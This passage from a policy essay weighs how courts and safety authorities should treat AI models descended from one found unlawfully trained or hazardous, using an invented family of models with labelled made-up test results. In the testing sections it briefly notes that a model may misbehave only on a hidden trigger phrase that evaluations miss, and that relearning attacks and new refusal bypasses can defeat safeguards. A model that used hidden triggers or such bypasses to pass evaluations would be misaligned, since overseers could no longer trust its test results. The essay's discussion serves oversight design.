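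This showing creates a presumption of taint. Under the federal rules of evidence, a presumption normally requires the other side to produce some evidence, but the plaintiff must still persuade the court. Mukherjee and Chang would also make the developer persuade the court. If T's developer has incomplete records and the experts are evenly divided, the developer wins under the ordinary rule but loses under theirs. They argue that only the developer knows how it trained the model, and point to patent law, where a manufacturer sometimes has to prove that it did not use a patented process. But Congress created that patent rule by statute, and they want judges to shift the burden without one.

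A developer can rebut the presumption by proving a clean lineage. It would produce a "Provenance Packet" containing a list of every training dataset, the licences for other people's data, and a chart showing which checkpoint each version started from. The list would include a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

*The AI Ouroboros and Copyright Laundering* (Mukherjee, 2025) would let a developer prove either that the model has a clean lineage or that the taint has been removed, by retraining from scratch on clean data or by unlearning. Filtering the parent's outputs would not count. Auditors would have to register their test methods in advance, and courts would treat technical probes for leftover training data only as supporting evidence. The abstract of the paper's first version mentioned only a clean lineage.

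Purging is the only option for F's maker, since F cannot have a clean lineage. Purging by retraining a model of P's size from scratch would take about a hundred times the compute used to make F, and unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, as the relearning attacks showed.

Disclosure would have two stages. The developer would first hand over the Provenance Packet, which only the other side's outside lawyers and experts could read. If the documents did not settle the matter, the court could appoint a neutral expert to test the model under seal and report the findings without revealing the weights. If a developer destroyed its records once it could foresee a lawsuit, the court could sanction it or infer that the records would have hurt its case.

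If the presumption stands, the court chooses from a ladder of remedies:

1. An injunction limited to the tainted components where possible, or a head-start ban lasting as long as lawful development would have taken.
2. Money, in the form of damages, a share of past profits or a continuing royalty.
3. Impoundment or destruction, for wilful and continued infringement or for taint that nobody can separate from the model.

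The court would apply the usual American test for injunctions, weighing whether the harm is irreparable, whether money would be enough, how hard the order would be on each side, and the public interest. A maker's innocence can reduce damages or soften the order, but neither innocence nor proof that the maker would have built an equally good model anyway rebuts the presumption.

### Testing the answers to the objections

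Mukherjee and Chang expect critics to say that the standard would discourage innovation. They reply that it applies only after a court has ruled against the parent. They also argue that developers would find lawful data, much as licensed music streaming grew after courts ruled against Napster. They expect compliance costs to fall as standard tools and certified clean datasets appear.

That is a fair answer for developers who choose a base model after the ruling, but F's maker chose P before it. A listener who gave up Napster could buy the same song elsewhere, whereas F's maker would have to find another base model, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result.

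The narrow trigger also makes the rule easy to avoid, because a developer that settles never receives an adverse finding. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court treated training on books as potentially fair use but did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated copies, and the parties then proposed a $1.5 billion settlement. Under the copyright proposal, a settlement would protect both the developer and the parent's descendants, so developers whose models have many descendants would have more reason to settle. The court's distinction between training and piracy creates another problem for P, because Mukherjee and Chang would treat training on pirated books as enough to taint it. Another court could penalise the piracy and still find the training lawful.

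Mukherjee and Chang say their standard does not change fair use, since each model's use of human-written works would still be assessed separately. But T's maker trained on P's mathematical reasoning and copied no books, so it has no use of the books to defend. It could lose because P's developer lost, even though its mathematics tutor does not compete with any of the books. Mukherjee and Chang accept that a good purpose at the end of the chain cannot excuse an infringement at the start, because otherwise one such use could excuse any number of earlier illegal steps.

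They also describe the standard as a rule of evidence, but it would change which models are unlawful. A presumption normally stands in for a fact that is hard to prove, and the defendant can defeat it by disproving that fact. If the presumed fact were that T contains expression copied from the books, T's maker could win by showing that it contains none, but under the proposal that would not be enough. A legislature would be better suited than a court to make this change to the law.

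### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, objects to orders that require deleting a whole model because of a little unlawful data. The FTC's wording, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" from such data, amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of the 13 trillion on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. If using them had been unlawful, this wording would require OpenAI to delete the model, as it would for a single unlawfully used 500-word blog post.

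Such a rule gives every claimant enormous leverage. The blogger could threaten the company's main product and demand a settlement far larger than the loss. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) gave the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI as a case where deletion was likely to be disproportionate. The later article leaves more room for deletion if a company turns out to have infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data.

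Under Wilf-Townsend's approach, a court would first estimate the model's value and how much of that value came from the unlawful data. If most of the value did, as was probably true of Cambridge Analytica's models, deletion is usually fair. If not, the court would ask how culpable the developer was, and compare the harm of deleting the model with the harm of leaving it in use, including harm to outsiders. Similarly, in property law, when a building slightly crosses a boundary, courts usually let it stand if its owner did not know and removal would be very expensive, but they make the owner pay for the land. Before ordering deletion, the court would also consider filters, further fine-tuning, unlearning or a fee for each infringing output.

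For a descendant, the court has to estimate the unlawful data's share across two steps. Suppose P's traces account for 60% of T's value, but the pirated books account for only 5% of P's ability at mathematics. Multiplying the two gives 3%, a crude estimate of the books' contribution to T. Because the "principally derived" test uses only the 60%, it can place T under a presumption of taint even though the books contributed so little.

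The copyright proposal allows for proportionality when the court chooses a remedy, so the two approaches might well leave T in the same position. They differ before that stage, because the presumption makes T's maker pay for lawyers, auditors and records to escape a restriction that was never likely to be justified. The two approaches also allocate the burden of proof differently. Mukherjee and Chang rely on a copyright rule that makes the infringer separate its lawful profits from its unlawful ones, while Wilf-Townsend notes that in ordinary disgorgement the claimant must offer a reasonable estimate of the wrongful gain. The ordinary rule is fairer to an honest outsider such as T's maker.

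Public authorities need to be especially careful with deletion orders. A private plaintiff who wins one can accept money from the company not to enforce it, so a valuable model may survive. An agency cannot properly accept money to let a company keep profiting from a violation, so its mistaken orders are more likely to destroy something useful.

### Hazard findings cannot wait for a court

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020 and won its ruling in February 2025. A delay of nearly five years is tolerable in a dispute about money, because a court can award damages for the whole period. But if P gives useful help with pathogens, the authority needs to act within days or weeks.

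The DeepSeek order rests on the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, under which a council of federal agencies recommends an exclusion and must explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. The named company has 30 days to reply, and the Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies. Foreign ownership alone is not sufficient grounds for exclusion. In an urgent national security case, a companion provision lets a single agency exclude a supplier from a purchase first and consider its reply afterwards.

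Courts become involved only at the end. Under the U.S. Code, a party has 60 days after being notified to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, which can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Inside Government Contracts (2019) explains that a supplier excluded by a single agency cannot use the ordinary channels for protesting a purchasing decision.

This procedure has a gap for descendants. The law requires officials to notify any source named in the order, which for the DeepSeek order means DeepSeek. If F were a fine-tune of a DeepSeek model, F's maker would lose its federal customers without notice, and it is unclear whether the maker could petition the court. The law also covers only government purchases. An authority that could take a model off the whole market would need stronger protections, including a hearing soon after any emergency measure.

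An emergency measure does not require proof that a danger is more likely than not. Suppose that suspending F for 30 days would cost its maker and customers $200,000, and that an accident during those days would cause $50 million of harm. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance of an accident exceeds

$200,000 / $50,000,000 = 0.4%.

Officials can justify almost anything this way by assuming a large enough disaster. They should therefore have to publish their estimates where that is safe, and the suspension should end automatically unless they renew it with better evidence. For a permanent withdrawal, the authority should have to prove the hazard with tests that others can repeat.

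The burden of proof should also depend on the evidence about whether models inherit hazards. Mukherjee and Chang argue that due process permits a presumption if there is a "rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed. Experiments can show how strong that connection is for a given hazard. On the evidence described earlier, F's maker should have to show that F has not inherited a fault, whereas the authority should test T before restricting it.

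Their main argument for shifting the burden, that the developer controls the evidence, is also weaker for hazards. If F's weights are public, the authority can download and test F, and needs only the training records from F's maker. If F is available only through a website, its maker should have to give testers access, and a refusal should leave the presumption in place.

### Wide rules, narrow rules and small firms

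A wide rule costs small developers a larger share of their budgets. Suppose a full Provenance Packet costs $20,000 to assemble and audit. That is 0.02% of the budget for a laboratory that spends $100 million on a model. T's maker spent about $7,000 on its single training pass over P's traces, so the packet would cost nearly three times as much as the training.

Mukherjee and Chang respond that small firms could repair individual components and use certified datasets, and that they could benefit from a clear rule because uncertainty about ruinous lawsuits may already deter them more than the rule would. The last point is reasonable. But repairing individual components would not help F's maker, because every weight in F started as one of P's, and certified datasets would help only with its next model.

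Regulators can easily find models built on open-weight models, because many developers publicly record which model they started from. Models distilled from closed ones are much harder to find. A broad rule would therefore fall mainly on developers who keep honest records, and would give them a reason to stop keeping them. It would also miss many copies. As Wilf-Townsend points out, an order telling Meta to delete its Llama model would not bind the people who hold millions of copies of it, or the tens of thousands of developers who have built on it.

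A rule that covered only models with P's weights would be easy to administer, but P's developer could evade it by selling a model distilled from P. This would matter less if P were restricted because it was found hazardous than if it were restricted because it was trained unlawfully, since distilled models do not reliably inherit everything from the original. But the authority would never learn about the distilled models that did inherit the hazard.

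The earlier compromise of wide disclosure and narrow bans would also suit small firms. Every commercial maker could file a one-page statement naming its base model, with a hash of the starting weights, and any models whose outputs it deliberately collected. Only makers whose models descend from a restricted one would have to produce a full packet, and the authority could pay for the first safety test of a small firm's model. Mukherjee and Chang's standard targets commercial deployment, which makes sense when the aim is to remove profits, but a hazard rule should also cover free models because a dangerous file that anyone can download may spread further than a paid service.

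### The invented family under both findings

Suppose a court has ruled that P's developer trained P unlawfully on pirated books, and a safety authority has separately found that P gives dangerous help when users disguise questions about pathogens as vaccine research. P's developer also made S, and four independent companies made F, M, T and C without knowing of either problem.

The authority sends each model 2,000 disguised requests and counts dangerous answers as failures. P fails 240 times (12%). A clean control, a comparable model with no connection to P, fails 10 times (0.5%). These results and those in the table are invented. The table's unlawful-training rows combine the copyright presumption with Wilf-Townsend's inquiries.

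| Model | Finding | Presumption | Evidence | Exception | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | Unlawful training | Tainted, because it started from P's weights | Hash of the starting weights matches P | Maker acted honestly and added its own data | Royalty, or time to move to another base |
| F | Hazard | Has P's fault | 210 failures (10.5%) | None, though honesty spares the maker a fine | Immediate suspension; removal of any public weights until F passes a retest |
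| M | Unlawful training | Tainted, because it contains P's changes | Comparison of weights after subtracting the base | Maker acted honestly | New merge without P, or royalty |
| M | Hazard | Uncertain until the maker identifies the other model | 70 failures (3.5%) | None, since merging has not diluted the fault enough | Suspension, repair and retest |
| S | Unlawful training | Tainted, because P's developer distilled it from P | Developer's own training records | None | Loss of profits, with a head-start ban or deletion |
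| S | Hazard | May have P's fault | 26 failures (1.3%) | Weakened link possible but unproved | Filter on disguised requests; 10,000 more trials |
| T | Unlawful training | Tainted under the copyright proposal | Invoices and a million traces | Maker paid honestly, and the books contributed little | None for T; P's developer gives up the fees |
| T | Hazard | None for pathogens | 0 failures | Not needed | None; authority keeps the results |
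| C | Unlawful training | None, since 2% is too small a share | Copyright owner would have to show a core ability came from P | Not needed | None |
| C | Hazard | None | 11 failures (0.55%) | Not needed | None based on descent; search of the corpus for dangerous text |

A different model ranks first under each of the two findings. S deserves the harshest treatment for unlawful training, while F is the most urgent hazard. If the authority applied one measure to all five, it would be too lenient with S or F, or too harsh with T and C.

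M's result shows why the authority has to test a merge. If M's failure rate followed the merging proportions and its other parent behaved like the control, M would fail 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 5.1% of the time. It actually fails 3.5% of the time, which is lower but still seven times the control's rate.

S is the hardest model to decide on. If S and the control had the same true failure rate, a gap as large as 26 failures against 10 would appear by chance in about 1% of comparisons, which is fairly strong evidence of a difference. But with five models under test, the chance that at least one would show such a gap by luck is nearly 5%. A filter and a larger test are reasonable responses, but withdrawing S on this evidence would be premature.

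The control helps the authority judge whether a failure rate is unusual for comparable models, but it does not establish what rate is safe. The authority also needs an absolute limit on failures, set before anyone sees the results. If one dangerous answer in 200 is too many, the authority should restrict C and the control as well, even though neither has a dangerous ancestor.

### What zero failures can prove

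T's perfect result is less reassuring than it looks. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through 2,000 independent trials without failing is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015, or 0.15%.

T could therefore fail about once in 670 disguised requests and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. At that rate, 100,000 such requests would produce about 150 dangerous answers. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately this upper limit on the failure rate. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the authority would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

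The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what users will ask. If the testers asked 20 questions 100 times each, they would learn a lot about those 20 questions and much less about the thousands of others users might ask.

No number of trials can rule out a trait that the prompts never bring out. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and none of the 2,000 test prompts contains it, the test will record no misbehaviour. The 0.15% limit applies only to requests like those in the test. For F, M and S, the authority can supplement behavioural tests by comparing their internal activations with those of P and their common base. For T, it has little to compare unless it can obtain T's original base model.

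### Release, retesting and notice

A restriction imposed because a model was trained unlawfully should end, without a safety test, once the maker has given up what it gained from the training. That could happen on the last day of a head-start ban or with the final royalty payment. A restriction imposed because of a hazard should have no fixed end date.

F's maker should know from the start what it has to achieve to have an order lifted. The DeepSeek law is weak on this point. Under the U.S. Code, officials must review every exclusion order at least once a year and may rescind it, but the council has discretion over whether to describe the steps that could lead it to withdraw its recommendation, and need do so only "where practicable". A hazard order should state the test, the number of trials and the highest acceptable failure rate. It should also require tests of related behaviours and tests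 under several system prompts, plus a relearning attack if the maker claims to have removed knowledge from a model whose weights are or will be public.

The authority must also limit repeated attempts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 1.8% chance of passing 2,000 trials without a failure. If its maker can try ten times, the chance that it passes at least once rises to about 17%. Testers should keep their prompts secret, write new ones for each attempt and require more trials after each failure.

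Clearance should apply to one set of weights, identified by its hash. If F's maker trains F further or merges it with another model, the new version needs its own test. F should get a shorter retest when it is given a new system prompt or more tools, because these can bring out behaviour that the original test missed. It should also get one when someone finds a new way to get past P's refusals, since the same method may well work on F. An annual review is a sensible minimum for unchanged models.

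Notice of a restriction has to reach makers who may not know that their model descends from a restricted one. Federal contractors already have a system for reporting excluded products. According to the National Law Review, a contractor that finds it has supplied or used an excluded product must report this within three business days and describe its corrective steps within ten. It must also check a government website for new orders every three months, which is too infrequent for a dangerous model.

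A public register of restricted models, searchable by hash, would let hosting sites and makers check for restrictions automatically every day. Each direct maker would also have to warn its customers and anyone known to have built on its model, so that the warning reaches later generations of models. The authority should give hosting sites a day or two to remove P before announcing that it helps with pathogens, because malicious users could learn from the announcement which file to download.

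The register should also record releases. If the authority withdraws its finding against P because the original test was faulty, it should immediately release every descendant it restricted only by presumption. A descendant that failed a sound test of its own should remain restricted, because the evidence against it does not depend on P.
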